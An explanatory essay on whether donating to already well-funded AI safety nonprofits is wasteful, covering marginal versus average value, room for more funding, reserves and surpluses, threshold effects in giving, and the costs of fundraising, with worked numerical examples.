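# Overfunding and marginal giving: are small donations to well-funded AI safety organizations wasteful?

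## The dispute and the terms it uses

Nonprofit organizations do much of the work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. They include research groups, policy institutes and training programmes, and most depend on gifts and grants. A few now have all the money they planned to spend, and donors disagree about whether it makes sense to give them more.

Suppose a donor has $1,000 to give, and the organization she admires most has already met its budget for the coming year. She can give to it anyway, or to a group she rates a little lower that still needs money for a researcher's salary. Many donors would say the first gift is wasted, since the organization's work will go ahead regardless. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) tells readers "do not be so afraid of modest amounts of 'overfunding'". Mowshowitz writes about AI and has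 three times helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds AI safety work among other things. His guide includes one organization that is already funded, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. He gives it his highest level of confidence and lists its funding needed as "None Right Now".

### Marginal and average value

Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar an organization receives. Average value is the good done by all of its spending, divided by the dollars spent. The two differ because a sensible organization funds its best work first, so each further dollar tends to add less than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns. The table shows an invented organization that planned a budget of $1 million, and the units of good are arbitrary.

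| Slice of income | What the slice pays for | Good done by the slice | Marginal value (units per $1,000) | Average value so far (units per $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $250,000 | Core research team | 1,000 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second $250,000 | A second team | 750 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Third $250,000 | Workshops and publications | 500 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Fourth $250,000 | Travel, equipment, office help | 250 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
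| $250,000 beyond the budget | Whatever comes next on the list | 100 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Once its budget is covered, this organization has an average value of 2.5 units per $1,000, but the next $1,000 adds only 0.4. A donor who gives based on its past average therefore expects about six times the value her gift will add. EA Forum's *Room for more funding* also warns that when returns diminish, estimates based on past average effectiveness overstate what extra money will do.

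In every real case, people can only guess how fast the value of extra money falls. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) describes several curves that people use. One is logarithmic, and seems to fit research fairly well. On that curve, every doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, so an organization with twice the budget gets half as much from its next dollar. Another curve is based on a remark by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that ten times the money might accomplish only about twice as much. If good grows as the b-th root of money, then 10^(1/b) = 2, and b is log₂10, or about 3.3. The slope of such a curve is always the average divided by b, so the next dollar does about 30% as much good as the average dollar at any size of budget. Karnofsky offered the remark as an intuition about one range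 of funding, so the 30% is not a reliable estimate. But the calculation does show that the next dollar can still do a fair amount of good when returns diminish steeply.

The next dollar can also do more good than earlier ones. Melanie Basnak, writing as a grantmaker, observes that lean organizations often put off marketing or growth because the results are uncertain and the operating budget is tight. Extra money can fund that work. This exception probably favours large gifts over a surprise $1,000. A commenter on the forum post *returns functions and funding gaps* argues that an organization expecting a large sum can take more risks, whereas small, unexpected amounts will probably go to the activity it rates lowest.

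### Room for more funding

Room for more funding is the additional money an organization could use at about its present effectiveness. Balsa Research, which Zvi founded to seek repeal of an American shipping law, does not work on AI, but its fundraising letter, printed in *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026), gives unusually clear numbers. Balsa brings in around $100,000 in a typical year. With $250,000 it would carry on mostly as it is and hire an editor. With $650,000 it would grow about as fast as its staff think realistic in twelve months. The additions they are considering include two analysts at about $150,000 each and someone to draft legislation for about $80,000. Beyond $650,000, hiring and time limit Balsa more than money does.

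Room for more funding also depends on what else the money could do. GiveWell (2021) counts only opportunities above a bar, which it sets in multiples of the good done by giving cash to poor households. In its illustration, programmes could use $5 million for malaria medicine in Chad and $5 million for the same in Burkina Faso, both eight times as good as cash, and $20 million for cash transfers in Nigeria. The same programmes have room for $10 million if the bar is eight and $30 million if it is one.

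The Centre for Effective Altruism makes a related distinction between two kinds of funding gap. A strict gap ends where more money would achieve nothing, an idea so harsh that the Centre doubts anyone believes it. A relative gap ends where another organization would do more with the money. If a donor to the invented organization has a best alternative that yields 1.5 units per $1,000, she should stop giving once the organization has raised $750,000, a quarter short of its budget. If her best alternative yields only 0.3 units, she should keep giving even after the organization has raised the full $1 million.

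### The two positions

The marginal view is a rule for comparing uses of money. Because dollars are scarce, each should go where it adds the most. A fully funded budget matters only as evidence that the next dollar would probably add more elsewhere. Someone who holds this view can grant that a gift beyond that budget does some good. She objects that the $1,000 then doesn't go to the group that cannot pay its researcher, and that admiration for the richer organization doesn't make up for this.

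Zvi gives two reasons to worry less about overfunding. First, more money relieves organizations of the pressure to raise next year's budget, which takes time, causes worry and distorts their plans. Second, he thinks donors should not think only on the margin, because doing so rewards organizations for leaving their best work at risk.

These reasons bear on the marginal view in different ways. Relief from fundraising is an effect of the next dollar, so an estimate of marginal value should already include it, and the disagreement is over its size. The argument about rewards concerns what organizations learn from donors' habits over many years, which even a careful calculation for one gift in one year will leave out.

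Zvi wants donors to stop insisting on being the funder of last resort, a donor who gives only when a project would otherwise go unfunded. He also wants some retrospective funding, which is money given in recognition of work already done. He thinks the AI Futures Project has a strong claim to it because its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave up what looked to be most of his net worth to keep his right to speak when he left OpenAI.

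Zvi qualifies his advice. He writes of "modest" overfunding without giving a number, and he tells donors whose gifts are large relative to an organization's needs to check with the organization first. He also leaves out of his guide any organization he considers a poor choice for marginal dollars within its own field. So he uses marginal reasoning himself but objects to relying on it alone.

He sorts needs into three bands. "Low" means that less than about $250,000 would probably fund the organization fully, "medium" means between $250,000 and $2 million, and "high" means that it could probably make good use of more than $2 million. He warned that the figures could soon be out of date, and a year later he had not found time to update the guide. The bands still help show when his advice to check matters. A small donor here is someone whose gift is too small to change an organization's plans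 alone, up to about $25,000. That is at most a tenth of what an organization in the medium band needs, and one eightieth of what one in the high band could use. But an organization in the low band might need only $40,000, so a donor giving it $25,000 should ask first, while one giving $1,000 will rarely need to.

GiveWell's *Some simple ways to check "room for more funding"* includes asking a charity how it would use additional funds in its most basic approach. GiveWell distinguishes the official use of a donation from what the donation results in, so the charity's answer needs careful interpretation. An organization may truthfully say it put a donor's $1,000 towards a researcher it was going to hire anyway, but the real effect of the gift is whatever the organization does with the $1,000 it saved.

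### Three meanings of "well-funded"

People who call an organization well-funded may mean that this year's budget is covered, that its reserve is full, or that a large donor will fill any gap. An organization can fit only one of these descriptions.

If only an organization's budget is covered, the donor needs to know what it would do with extra money before its next round of fundraising. It might start something outside the plan, or it might add to its reserve, the unspent and unrestricted money it keeps in case its income falls. The reserve determines its runway, which is how long it can keep going on the money it holds. An organization that spends $1 million a year and holds $250,000 has a runway of three months. Overfunding means income above what an organization planned to spend and to hold in reserve for the period. If this organization planned to build its reserve up to $500,000, it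 could take in another $250,000 before overfunding began. The $1,000 in the opening example may therefore not be overfunding.

Once the reserve is also full, further gifts are surplus, and the donor has to ask whether anything the surplus could buy is worth more than her alternatives. The AI Futures Project seems close to this point, since Zvi describes it as comfortably funded through the medium term. He lists his own blog's need as "None" and says he is completely fine as he is, but adds that the blog could plausibly absorb a lot, perhaps by hiring help or growing into a news operation. An organization can therefore have uses for money it doesn't need, and a donor has to judge how good those uses are.

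An organization with a large donor may have very little in the bank. The value of a gift from someone else then depends on how the large donor would respond. Displacement, which donors also call funging, happens when one donor's gift leads another to give less to the same organization. The displacement share, f, is the fraction of a gift that other donors offset by giving less. If a $1,000 gift leads a foundation to give $600 less, f is 0.6, the organization is $400 better off, and the value of the other $600 depends on what the foundation does with it. In 2021, GiveWell told its donors to expect a similar effect because it had more money that year than it could place above its bar. New gifts to most of its top charities would in effect lead it to save more of a large funder's money for later.

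That large funder also dominates AI safety. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the foundation's assets at about $10 billion more. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, all donors together gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, while Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to give over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient, which is 80,000 Hours' primary funder, shared the 2025 figure with it privately, and outsiders cannot check it. 80,000 Hours also cites an estimate that Coefficient provided well over half of the field's funding through 2024.

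Other money comes from individuals, Longview Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn created. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individuals who donate significant sums, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). There may soon be many more such donors, because the co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged shares that KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion.

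Funding gaps may still go unfilled. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that between 30 and 60 people in the world do this work, and one of them has to notice a gap before a foundation can fill it. A Coefficient Giving director told 80,000 Hours that when the organization is short of grantmakers, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees also try to keep any single funder's share of their income below half.

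The backers' fortunes are uncertain too. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted shared a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that much of both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI. After such a crash, an organization that had relied entirely on a rich donor would have to live on its reserve.

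## How a nonprofit sets its budget and what it does with a surplus

Nonprofits usually decide what to spend before they know what they will receive. They cover any shortfall from savings and end a good year with a surplus. How soon an extra $1,000 does good depends on when in the year it arrives and what the board does with the surplus.

### The budget year

Propel Nonprofits' *10 Step Annual Budget Checklist* (2024) recommends starting the next budget at least three months before the financial year ends, so that the board can approve it before the new year begins. Staff agree on goals and estimate income. AICPA & CIMA, a professional body for accountants, advises them to look at several past years, since one year cannot show a trend.

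Past income is a less reliable guide to next year's when a few large grants supply most of it. For example, an organization might plan to spend $2 million next year. Funders have promised it $1.4 million, and small donors reliably give $200,000. A foundation that gave $500,000 last year seems 80% likely to renew, which adds $400,000 to the forecast and brings expected income to $2 million. But actual income will be $2.1 million if the foundation renews, leaving a $100,000 surplus, or $1.6 million if it doesn't, leaving a $400,000 shortfall. A donor who sees the surplus may conclude that the organization has too much money, even though it budgeted sensibly for an uncertain grant.

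Staff and board also have to agree on how much of this uncertainty to accept, which is a step in the *10 Step Annual Budgeting Checklist* (2019), a version of the same checklist from NNEDV, an American network against domestic violence. One way to handle the unknowns is to write two budgets. The base budget covers what the organization will do with the income it expects, and the stretch budget adds what it would do with more.

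The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025), which tries to alert the public and policymakers to the dangers of superintelligent AI, published a budget of roughly this kind. Its middle projection for 2026 was about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. It expected to spend more than $10 million if it grew more and took on more large projects. Personnel costs make up about two thirds of the middle projection, so most of the uncertainty is about hiring. MIRI said its funding was part of the reason it did not yet know whether it would add one or two people to its communications team or many more.

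Start dates also affect how much new staff add to a budget. MIRI's projection includes $600,000 to $1 million for new staff and accounts for some of them starting after January 1. Someone who costs $200,000 a year adds only $100,000 to this year's budget if she starts in July. A director who can't afford a full year of a new hire can therefore choose a later start date instead of giving up the hire.

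Hiring plans can also change after the board has approved the budget. The head of Forethought, which researches how to navigate the transition to superintelligent AI, wrote during a hiring round that the applicants were better than expected, so Forethought might want to make offers to more people than it could pay. An organization in that position can use extra money within weeks, and a donor who looked only at its approved budget would not know this.

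During the year, staff compare results with the budget. The regulator for England and Wales advises trustees to do so at least once a month, according to Mondaq's *Revised guidance for trustees on how to manage their charity's finances*. If income is higher than planned, the board can revise the budget. Blackbaud's *10 Considerations for Creating a Budgeting Process* suggests putting significant changes through a documented approval process. That takes some effort, so a board is unlikely to revise the budget for an extra $1,000, though it might after several months of high income. A gift that arrives in March can therefore contribute to a revision in June, but one that arrives on December 30 will almost certainly carry over into the next year.

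### Restricted gifts and the reserve

A restricted gift is for a purpose set by the donor, such as a particular research project. Management and the board can use an unrestricted gift for anything within the organization's mission. Most small gifts are unrestricted, while large grants often come with conditions, so an organization can have plenty of project money and still struggle to cover general costs such as accounting. An unrestricted $1,000 may be worth more to it than you would guess from its bank balance. Forethought asks for fairly unrestricted support because its research focus might change.

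Restricting a gift to a project has an effect only if the project would otherwise have received less money. If the organization would have paid for the project anyway, the gift frees general funds for something else.

The *Operating Reserves Policy Toolkit* (2010) advises boards to use the reserve for large costs outside the budget as well as for lost income. Only unrestricted money counts towards the reserve, and any that the organization has already put into buildings or equipment isn't available in an emergency. Suppose the organization with the $2 million budget lists net assets of $1.5 million, which looks like nine months of spending. If $500,000 is restricted and $300,000 is tied up in its offices, it has only $700,000 in reserve, or a little over four months of spending.

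The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, reports in *Charity reserves policies* that fewer than a quarter of a sample of charities with incomes over £500,000 stated the correct figure for their reserves. Many trustees seemed to think that reserves were the same as total unrestricted funds. A donor who calls an organization well-funded after a glance at its accounts could easily make the same mistake.

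Advice on how much to hold in reserve varies. Candid's *How much should my nonprofit have in its operating reserve?* gives three to six months of expenses as a common goal, with one full payroll as the minimum and two years' budget as the maximum. It adds that organizations that rely on periodic grants need more than those with regular contracts or fees, which would put most AI safety groups towards the upper part of the range. MIRI aims for two years, Candid's maximum. The Charity Commission's *Charity reserves* gives no range and advises trustees to set a target that fits their charity's circumstances.

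How much money an organization appears to have also depends on the time of year. Kendeda Fund's *Operating Reserves for Organizational Resilience*, which describes a foundation's experience of funding its grantees' reserves, passes on a recommended minimum of three months' expenses at the lowest point of the year. An organization that has a $1 million reserve and receives its whole $2 million in January will then have $3 million in the bank. It will spend $2 million of this by December, so it will look three times as rich in January as at the end of the year.

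Money that enters a reserve may stay there for a long time. Nonprofit Accounting Basics advises that the board should have to approve any withdrawal. The National Council of Nonprofits suggests that the reserve policy should say when staff may draw on the money and how soon they must pay it back. These rules are sensible for an emergency fund, but they mean a director can't freely spend a donor's $1,000 on a good idea once it has gone into the reserve. Part of a reserve may also be meant to cover the cost of closing down. Kate Sayer, an accountant, points out in *New Charity Commission guidance on reserves* (2016) that the regulator, in its revised guidance, expects charities to plan for the risk of an unplanned closure.

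A reserve can also be too large. In a research report, the Charity Commission warned that high reserves tie up money that charities could and should spend on their work. Boards therefore need to decide how to use money above the target, and that decision matters more to a donor than the size of the reserve.

### Where the surplus goes

The organization in the earlier example planned to spend $2 million and received $2.1 million. It already holds its full reserve target of $1 million, which is six months of spending, so the extra $100,000 is overfunding in the strict sense. That $100,000 would pay for about 18 days at its usual rate of spending, and $1,000 of it would pay for about 4.4 hours. The organization can do four things with the money. The figures in the table are illustrations.

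| Use of the surplus | What $100,000 changes | What $1,000 contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to the reserve | Runway grows from six months to six months and 18 days | 4.4 hours of runway |
| Spend it on the next item | The organization pays for a workshop and some contract research that it had left out of the budget | 1% of their cost |
| Bring a hire forward | A researcher on $200,000 a year starts in January instead of July | Just under two days of her work |
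| Deduct it from the next appeal | The organization asks donors for $1.9 million instead of $2 million | $1,000 that other donors can use elsewhere |

Adding the surplus to the reserve is the easiest choice, and a common one. Kahn Litwin's *How much should my nonprofit have in its operating reserve?* explains that most organizations build their reserves by moving part of an unrestricted surplus into them. Here the reserve is already full, so the extra 18 days help only if a crisis lasts longer than the one the board planned for. Those days still have some value, but less than the first month of runway had.

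Spending on the next item uses the money sooner, but the simplest version of diminishing returns implies that the item will be worse than everything already in the budget. Lean organizations are an exception because, as one grantmaker observed, they often put off marketing and growth. In the grantmaker's example, a group with two staff gets enough money for four. One of the new hires might advise very rich donors, whom the original two never had time to approach, and could do more good per dollar than some of the group's existing work.

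AICPA & CIMA similarly say that nonprofits short of money often consider legal help, finance, information technology and human resources last, even though their plans depend on these functions. The next dollar may therefore go to something the organization should already have bought.

This reason to give is weaker when an organization has a full reserve. The grantmaker was describing lean groups, and a group that holds six months of spending could probably have hired the marketing person already if its board had wanted one. The grantmaker also admits to judging mostly by average cost-effectiveness, so the claim about the next dollar is based on experience with particular hires, not measurement.

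Bringing a planned hire forward uses a surplus without raising later budgets, which matters to directors. A new permanent position costs $200,000 every year, so a single surplus of $100,000 can't support it for long. But if a researcher was going to start in July at that rate, starting her in January costs an extra $100,000 once, and the organization gets six more months of work that it already thought worth paying for. This works only if the organization has found her by January and she is free to start.

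The last option is to ask for less. Raising $1.9 million instead of $2 million may save staff some time but otherwise leaves the organization's program unchanged, so most of the benefit depends on what other donors do with the $100,000 they no longer need to give. Even if the organization asks for the full $2 million, a foundation that sees the extra $100,000 in the organization's accounts may take that amount off its next grant. Charity Excellence's *UK Charity Reserves Policy Template* warns that funders may be unwilling to support a charity whose reserves are too high.

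A board will probably mix these uses. It might spend $50,000 to start the researcher in April and $20,000 on the workshop, and carry over the other $30,000. Nobody at the organization will decide separately what to do with one donor's $1,000. Asking what the organization would do with another $100,000 is more useful than asking about another $1,000, because the director has probably thought about the larger sum.

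### What it costs to carry money over

A surplus that sits in the bank until next year is not wasted, because the organization can still spend it. If it spends the money on the same kind of work a year later, the donor loses whatever good the money would have done by arriving sooner. She also bears the risk that the organization closes, or turns to work she values less, before it spends the money.

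Both losses can go into a simple calculation. Let d be the share of a project's value that disappears with each year of delay, and r the yearly chance that the organization closes or changes course. A gift that waits t years then keeps a fraction of its value equal to

(1 − d)^t × (1 − r)^t

Suppose d is 10% and r is 5%. After one year, $1,000 does as much good as $855 would have done immediately. After two years the equivalent is $731, and after five years it is $457. These rates are invented, and the formula assumes the money is worthless once the organization closes, which understates its value if the remaining funds would go to a similar group.

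On these numbers, a director achieves more by holding $1,000 for a year and then spending it on good work than by spending it at once on something half as valuable. Donors who want an organization to prove its need by spending everything before December encourage the worse choice.

The rates may be higher in AI safety than elsewhere. MIRI's staff think the next few years may be an especially important window of opportunity. Someone who agrees might put d at 30%, in which case $1,000 is worth $665 after one year and $442 after two. A donor who expects advanced AI very soon therefore has more reason than most to avoid an organization that will leave her money in the bank.

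A donation takes effect when the organization's total spending rises above what it would have been without the gift. That date is hard to estimate. The accounts might show that the organization spent all of last year's surplus by March, but it would have paid those salaries anyway. If it raises its full budget every year and leaves the surplus alone, the extra $1,000 buys its 4.4 hours only when the reserve runs out, which could take ten years or never happen. If the board adds the surplus to next year's budget, the delay is about a year.

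### Hires and other large steps

If a researcher costs $200,000 and an organization will hire her only when it has the whole sum, most gifts of $1,000 will not affect the decision. That does not necessarily mean small gifts accomplish nothing.

Suppose that, as far as the donor knows, the organization's shortfall is equally likely to be any amount up to $200,000. Her $1,000 makes the difference if the shortfall is $1,000 or less, which has a probability of 1 in 200. If the researcher would do 600 units of good, the expected effect of the gift is 600/200, or 3 units. The gift will most likely do nothing, but its expected effect equals the average good done per $1,000 of the researcher's $200,000 cost.

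The average here covers only this one hire, not everything the organization does, which includes earlier and probably better spending. The calculation answers the worry that small gifts are too small to matter, but it doesn't show that the next hire is as useful as the first.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan makes this argument in general form in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the butcher's orders, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is ordered. The same is true for a crate of any size T, because a shopper has a 1 in T chance of triggering an order for T chickens.

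Kagan then corrects his own description by saying that the day's total matters, not who was the 25th customer. If the shop sells exactly 50 chickens, every customer made a difference, because without any one of them the total would have been 49. If it sells 67, no single customer did. Likewise, a donor doesn't have to give last to make a difference. If gifts for the researcher add up to exactly $200,000, everyone who gave $1,000 was necessary. If they add up to $230,000, the organization would have hired the researcher even if any one of those donors had given nothing.

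Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that this reasoning often fails because people know more about their situation than it assumes. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One more sale could lead him to print 5,000 more shirts, so Kagan's rule would put the chance of that at about 1 in 5,000. The real chance is close to zero, because sales never come near 18,000. Budolfson thinks most supply chains contain buffers like Richard's unsold shirts. In his view, the distance to the tipping point affects the odds far more than the number of people involved.

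Kagan accepts the principle. He describes a shopper who learns for certain that the butcher will sell 66 other chickens that day, and agrees that her purchase then has no expected effect on the butcher's orders. So he and Budolfson differ mainly over how much people usually know.

Economist Steven McMullen and philosopher Matthew Halteman side with Kagan. In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), they reply that a shopper who knows a buffer exists still doesn't know how close it is to running out. If a shop restocks only when its warehouse is nearly empty, the warehouse works like a large crate. In *Counting Your Chickens* (2022), Isaacs, Lerner and Russell work out how uncertain a shopper must be for the argument to hold. They use an estimate that a million extra purchases lead farms to raise about 760,000 more chickens. If a shopper's uncertainty about yearly sales has a standard deviation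 of 10 million birds, one purchase adds at least 0.68 of a chicken in expectation, close to the average of 0.76. The average stops being a good guide when her uncertainty about total sales is small compared with the number of sales between one change in production and the next.

The same holds for hires. The table below assumes that the organization hires another researcher at every additional $200,000. Where the donor has a best guess, her uncertainty around it follows a bell curve.

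| What the donor believes about the distance to the next hire | Chance that $1,000 tips it | Expected effect compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Anything up to $200,000 is equally likely | 1 in 200 | The same |
| Probably about $100,000, with a standard deviation of $100,000 | About 1 in 203 | 99% |
| Probably about $100,000, with a standard deviation of $25,000 | About 1 in 93,000 | 0.2% |
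| Anything up to $20,000 is equally likely | 1 in 20 | Ten times as much |

Ordinary uncertainty is enough to bring the expected effect of a gift back to the average. But a donor can learn more than a shopper can, because she can ask the organization how close it is to making a hire. If she learns that it is within $20,000, her gift is worth ten times the average in expectation. If it is about $100,000 away and the director is fairly sure of that figure, her gift almost certainly won't affect this year's hiring.

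In the current year, an organization with a full reserve resembles Richard's business. It could have drawn on the reserve if it had badly wanted another researcher, so a lack of money is probably not what stops it from hiring. The director may not have found the right person, or may not have time to manage a new hire. The donor knows that the organization is far from any point at which $1,000 would change its plans, so Budolfson is right about the current year.

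However, Budolfson's example depends on an assumption that does not hold for money. For simplicity, he supposes that Richard's paper shirts fall apart after a month, so no stock carries over, whereas a nonprofit can keep its cash in the bank. Two hundred gifts of $1,000 will pay for a researcher whether they arrive in one month or over five years, provided the organization eventually spends them. A full reserve therefore delays a gift's effect without removing it, and over several years Kagan's average is the better estimate, minus what is lost through the delay.

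Whether the organization spends the money depends on how the board treats its reserve target. Isaacs and colleagues compare two imaginary shops. Frugalmart orders the number of chickens it expects to sell, and ProdigalCo orders that number plus a thousand. ProdigalCo wastes far more, but an extra sale changes both shops' orders by the same amount, because ProdigalCo's surplus is always a thousand. Similarly, if a board always keeps $1 million and spends whatever comes in above that, the size of the reserve makes no difference to what an extra dollar does. If the board instead raises its target after every good year, the reserve grows with each gift, and a donor's $1,000 may never be spent on the work.

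Even if a nonprofit's board spends its surplus, a small donor may be right not to give. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) suggests comparing the number of people needed to get through a buffer with the number willing to help. If the next hire is 200 gifts away and only 20 people are thinking of giving, their combined gifts can't fund it this year, and they lose little by supporting a group that could use the $20,000 now. If 500 people are thinking of giving, none of them can be confident that the gifts will fall short of funding the hire.

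## What a gift saves in fundraising

An organization that ends the year with a surplus can ask its donors for less the next year and spend less time raising money. Zvi thinks this is a good reason not to fear modest overfunding. The strength of that reason depends on how much time and money fundraising takes, and how much of each one gift saves.

### What fundraising costs

Staff time is the easiest cost to count. Fiennes, Bull and Sandford (2022), in *Understanding and Reducing the System Costs of Foundations’ Application Processes*, estimate that British charities spend at least £900 million a year applying to foundations, or 5.6% of what they raise that way. For charities with incomes below £100,000, the figure is at least 17.5%. Few charities keep track of this. When asked how many applications they made and how long each took, they gave answers that accounted for only about half the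 staff time spent on applications.

The people who spend time fundraising are often those whose work donors want to support. Fiennes and colleagues quote Sarah Gilbert, who devised the Oxford-AstraZeneca Covid vaccine. She had trained for years to do science, but her main activity had long been raising money. In April 2020 she thought a lack of money was the most likely reason her team might fail to make a vaccine.

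Fundraising also changes the work. Zvi argues that people who regularly have to justify their existence plan around the next application and favour projects that outsiders can easily judge. They also can't commit to anything ambitious, because the money may run out first. He offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, and counting the hours spent on fundraising would not capture these losses.

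Large organizations have these worries too. Abraham Rowe founded a small animal welfare group and later worked at a nonprofit with about 100 times its revenue. In *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* (2023), he writes that both had about the same number of donors giving over $1,000. Many large organizations like this get more than 95% of their budget from two or three funders, sometimes from one. Rowe did no fundraising himself, and his employer had no major trouble raising money. He still spent an "unfortunately large" amount of time thinking about fundraising, because losing one funder could ruin an organization that relies on so few.

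Fundraising burdens donors too. According to Zvi, Jaan Tallinn created the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely so he could truthfully say that he didn't control grant decisions. Otherwise he would have had to wonder whether everyone he talked to was after his money.

Zvi has avoided most of this. Anonymous donors support his work as a public intellectual on terms he calls "essentially unconditional". They sometimes tell him what they think but never try to influence his decisions, and he feels no pressure to make his work look good to future funders. He says his blog exists because of this support.

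His case is good evidence of what large, lasting support can do, since it lets him write full time and mostly not worry about money. A stranger's $1,000 could not have done that, and it can't now because he already has that security. But he says that extra money is motivating and that paid subscriptions help his morale, so a small gift may do some good unrelated to his budget.

### Evidence from science

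The best measurements of the time spent seeking grants come from scientists. In *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (2013), Herbert, Barnett and colleagues surveyed 285 Australian researchers who had just submitted 632 proposals to the country's main medical research fund. An average proposal took 34 working days. Across all 3,727 proposals the fund received, that came to about 550 years of work, worth AU$66 million in salaries, or 14% of the money the fund gave out. Only 731 proposals were funded, so applicants spent about 173 working days per grant awarded.

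Researchers estimated their own hours from memory, and only 30 of the 51 research offices contacted agreed to pass on the survey. But the researchers answered before they knew who had won, so annoyance at losing could not have led them to exaggerate. The estimate leaves out administrative help and reviewers' time, so the total time spent was probably higher.

Spending longer on a proposal did not improve its chances. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) found the same among 195 American astronomers and psychologists, whose proposals took the lead researcher 116 hours on average and co-investigators another 55. But those who wrote more proposals won more money, so each researcher has a reason to keep applying. *The impact of funding deadlines on personal workloads, stress and family relationships* (Herbert, Coveney and colleagues, 2014) surveyed Australian researchers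 about preparing proposals. Of the 215 who answered, 97% said it always came before other work, and 87% said it came before personal commitments.

Shorter application forms help less than you might expect. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes a smaller Australian scheme whose applicants needed about seven days each. But its typical grant was AU$60,000 to AU$75,000, and most applicants got nothing. At the salaries in the larger survey, the time spent on the 304 applications to its four rounds was worth about AU$1.1 million. The scheme awarded AU$1.2 million, so applicants used about 94 cents' worth of time per dollar awarded.

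*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) offers an explanation from the economic theory of contests. In its model, researchers have ideas of differing value and choose how much effort to put into their proposals. Good ideas are easier to write up well, so a funder can use the proposals to find them. A researcher whose idea falls just below the cut would put in effort worth up to the idea's full value to get the grant, so the winners have to write proposals strong enough that this researcher gives up. When there are fewer grants, the researcher just below the cut has a better idea, and the winners have to work harder.

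In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the time lost to writing proposals is worth about 58% of the value of the funded research if 45% of researchers win grants, and about 78% if 15% do. These figures assume that reviewers never make mistakes, and they rest on numbers chosen to illustrate the model, not taken from data. When grants are scarce, reviewers' mistakes reduce the waste, because polishing a proposal helps less if the result is partly luck. The length of the form makes no difference in the model, because effort depends on the size of the prize and the number of winners. When the Australian fund halved its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on it than before.

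A gift from someone who doesn't ask for a proposal spares an organization the work of competing for a grant. But if the gift lets it skip a grant round, the organizations still in the round may work just as hard on their proposals, so most of the effort saved is that organization's own.

Zvi also thinks that secure people do better and bolder work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested something close to this in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They compared life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had chosen as investigators, between 1993 and 1995 according to Slate, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute gives long-term, flexible support and tolerates early failure, while the government grants come with shorter reviews and less patience. The Hughes investigators published high-impact papers at a much higher rate.

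The institute picks people it expects to do well, and comparing them with similar scientists only partly corrects for that. Its investigators also get several advantages at once, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from freedom to fail and how much from writing fewer applications. Still, the result fits Zvi's account of his own career, and both concern support that lasts for years and covers much of a person's work.

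These results apply to some nonprofits better than others. An Australian proposal ran to between 80 and 120 pages and had about a one in five chance of being funded. An established AI safety organization may get most of its money from a few funders who already know it, so 14% is probably too high for its applications. The 5.6% for British charities may be closer, although it leaves out donor meetings and public appeals. A very small research group is more like a laboratory, because the person writing the applications would otherwise be doing the research. For both, the work continues after a win, since researchers often have to start on the next application once a grant arrives, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*.

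### What charities do when they receive a grant

In *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (2003), economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne used the tax returns of American charities to study directly whether organizations with more money do less fundraising. They looked at 233 arts organizations and 534 social service organizations. For each extra $1,000 of government grants, the arts organizations spent $265 less on fundraising and the social service organizations spent $54 less.

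Only $21 of the $265 saving came from officers' salaries, compared with about $153 from fundraising staff and $53 from outside professionals. In the social service organizations, Andreoni and Payne could detect no change in spending on officers. This seems to be evidence against the idea that donations free up leaders' time, but these were large organizations. The arts groups received an average of $6.1 million a year in donations and could afford to hire fundraisers. At an organization with ten staff, the director probably does much of the fundraising herself, so more of the saving would be her time.

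The second study measures what the relief costs. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, followed 8,062 charities, mostly in human services, between 1985 and 2002. A simple comparison of grants and donations would mislead, because a hurricane, say, brings in more of both. They therefore used changes in grants that went with the seniority of a state's members of Congress, which donors have little reason to care about. They estimated three things:

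- An extra $1,000 in grants leads a charity to spend $141 less on fundraising.
- Each dollar of fundraising brings in about $5.64 in donations, so spending $141 less loses the charity about $800.
- Donations actually fall by $757, so donors who hear about the grant don't seem to give less because of it, and may give slightly more.

The charity therefore gains $1,000 from the grant and saves $141 on fundraising, but loses $757 in donations, leaving it with $384 more for its work. If it had kept up its fundraising, it would have had about $1,040 more.

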